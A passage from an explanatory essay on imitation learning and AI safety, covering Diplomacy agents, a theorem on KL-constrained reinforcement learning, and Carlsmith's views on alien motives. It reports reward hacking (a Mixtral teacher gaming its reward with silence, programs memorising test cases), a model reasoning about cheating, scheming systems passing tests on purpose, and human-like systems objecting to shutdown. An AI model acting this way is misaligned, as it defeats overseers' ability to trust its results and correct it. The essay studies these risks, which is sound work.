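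Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without search, and still predicted people better than that network did. But Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people, so the result doesn't show how far they surpassed the players they learned from.

### Diplomacy, where other people's choices matter

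A model of human choices can also help a program play better when other people's choices affect the result. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and reveal their orders at the same time. They need to cooperate, but in the version researchers usually study, they can communicate only through their moves.

With a fairly strong pull towards human play (λ = 0.1), Jacob and colleagues' program predicted people's orders about as well as an imitator and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that imitator. A much weaker pull (λ = 0.001) made it score about 5 percent more than programs whose search had no such pull, and predict people better too.

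*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added self-play. Its program, Diplodocus, modelled the other players with a range of values of λ, since some people play more conventionally than others. It used a low λ for its own moves, which let it respond well to human-like play without having to play that way itself.

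Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and the players were anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. An earlier program that learned without human games had done very well against copies of itself but badly against human-like players, as did the cooking agents in Overcooked.

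These programs did well even though their models of people were ordinary, imperfect imitators. Imperfect imitation was enough because the score in a game is what the players actually want, and an odd move can do no harm outside the game.

### How a system can stay close and still go wrong

When a reward only roughly captures what people want, designers may also rely on the human model to rule out harmful behaviour. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* argues that even a very good human model may fail at this.

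Suppose a person would never disable a security camera, but an imitator gives that action a probability of one in a million because it can't rule the action out. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about a millionth of a nat, so the imitator seems very accurate. A new system that always disables the camera has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. If its designers limit its total divergence from the imitator to 20 nats, it can disable the camera and stay under the limit.

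The paper's main theorem shows that an ideal imitator must leave openings of this kind. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The imitator considers every program that could be choosing the person's actions. It gives shorter programs more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.
2. For every program that describes a person, there is a reward-seeking variant. It acts in the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward almost as well as possible.
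3. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It needs these to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan.
4. All the data so far fit the original program and its variant equally well. The imitator therefore keeps giving the variants at least about 2^−Δ of their originals' weight.
5. When the event happens, a system can switch to pursuing the reward at a total cost of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

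This limit stays the same no matter how long the system acts after the switch. More human data raises it only very slowly, by making simple events that have never happened harder to find. Developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions, even with enormous datasets.

The result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is probably safe. If Δ were 20, an imitator left to itself would start pursuing the reward only about once in a million such events. But a system trained to earn reward has an incentive to seek out that possibility and make it happen every time.

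The theorem describes an ideal predictor that nobody could build, and Δ might be large in practice. Δ includes the length of a number calculated from past predictions, which the paper describes as hard to interpret. The conclusion that the switch is dangerous also depends on the assumption that near-perfect reward would require something harmful, such as taking control of the reward.

The researchers therefore tried a simpler experiment with Mixtral, a language model. They trained a system to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the system's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

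With 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then output nothing either, which counted as a neutral reply and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used many of its nats to start the silence. After that, Mixtral itself was likely to continue it, so staying silent used very few more. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but kept it up less reliably.

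A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior Mixtral would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model compared the conversations and chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that a system can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. It also shows that a per-token average can be misleading, since twenty nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, which sounds very close to the original.

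The proposed remedy is to keep the system close to the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks for help. As long as the imitator's shortlist includes the true model of the person, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any system within 20 nats of the imitator is also within 20 nats of the person. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language. The researchers expect the approach to allow performance somewhat better than human, but not the best possible.

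### Using imitation only as a start

Developers can also train a model to predict human text first, and then switch from imitation to rewarding correct answers. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.

The model of people only has to succeed occasionally, because training can reinforce the successes. If it solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, 64 attempts have a 73 percent chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, all 64 will almost certainly fail, leaving training nothing to reinforce.

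Rewarding a model only for answers that pass a check removes even errors that everyone makes. A model that writes 45 for 52 − 17 gets no reward, however many people would write the same. But this training can also introduce errors that people wouldn't make. If a test checks only three cases, a program that stores those three answers gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports that in 2024 developers trained all the leading language models with a KL penalty. Such a penalty should keep a model's reasoning closer to human writing, but its strength can be hard to set. When the researchers tried a fixed penalty for each token, it no longer restrained their system once the system had found a strategy that earned enough reward. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the system never learned the task.

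Models show some signs of becoming less human-like after this kind of training. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's choices, and more so in newer models. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, quoted a model's private reasoning from OpenAI's research on scheming. While considering whether to cheat on a task, the model kept repeating phrases like "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade" among more or less normal sentences.

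Carlsmith thought it reasonable to see an alien mind in this, but was unsure how to interpret it. A striking passage doesn't show how often models reason this way, and odd wording doesn't necessarily mean odd goals. He also mentioned evidence that models keep human ideas of character. After training on bad code, a model may start behaving badly in general, as if it had concluded it was the kind of person who writes such code.

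### Does safety depend on the imitation?

Some people think imitation could make these systems safe, but expect developers to lose that safety. Yudkowsky praised amplification on the grounds that an exact copy of a person would avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, but he didn't expect anyone to have such a copy in time. Carlsmith summarises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as arguing that current methods will produce AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligent one would take over and create a world that people would find worthless.

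Cohen and Hutter's argument also gives a reason to worry about the move to reinforcement learning, because it covers systems that imitate people but not those that plan over the long term for a reward. The commenter who calculated the size of an amplified team makes the same distinction within Christiano's scheme. He thinks a new system would be safe if it imitated the team, but unsafe if it maximised a reward the team gives. If he is right, the version in the FAQ, which relies mostly on the team's approval, is less safe than pure imitation.

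Carlsmith thinks that strange motives in AI are plausible but don't make catastrophe inevitable. An image classifier processes pictures very differently from people and can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, yet it handles most new pictures well. In his view, a safe system needs to follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, but it doesn't need values that people could trust with unlimited power. He wouldn't trust a human with that power either.

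Someone in the audience objected that a classifier doesn't search. Two people may agree about every ordinary choice, but if each searches hard enough for the best possible option, they may find strange options they disagree about completely. This is a serious objection to relying on good behaviour in ordinary situations. Something similar happened with the silent teacher, where training produced a behaviour the original model would almost never have shown.

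Carlsmith agreed that search was a reason for concern. He hoped that a system could reject dishonest actions, as an honest person does, without looking for the most honest action. But he accepted that a system with long-term goals might look for ways around its prohibitions, so the prohibitions would have to cover enough of the alternatives.

Human-like motives might not be reassuring. Carlsmith notes that an AI system's situation would be very strange for a person, and that people don't generally let others shut them down or alter their minds. A system that kept more of its human character might likewise object to safety measures.

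He thinks that how human-like these systems remain and how they behave in new situations are empirical questions. Developers can train a system in a certain way, test it in safe situations it hasn't seen before, and learn to predict the results. He would also prefer them to test a system thoroughly before giving it more power, and to avoid making it more capable at the same time. But a scheming system could behave well in the tests on purpose, so developers would need another way to rule out scheming before trusting the results.
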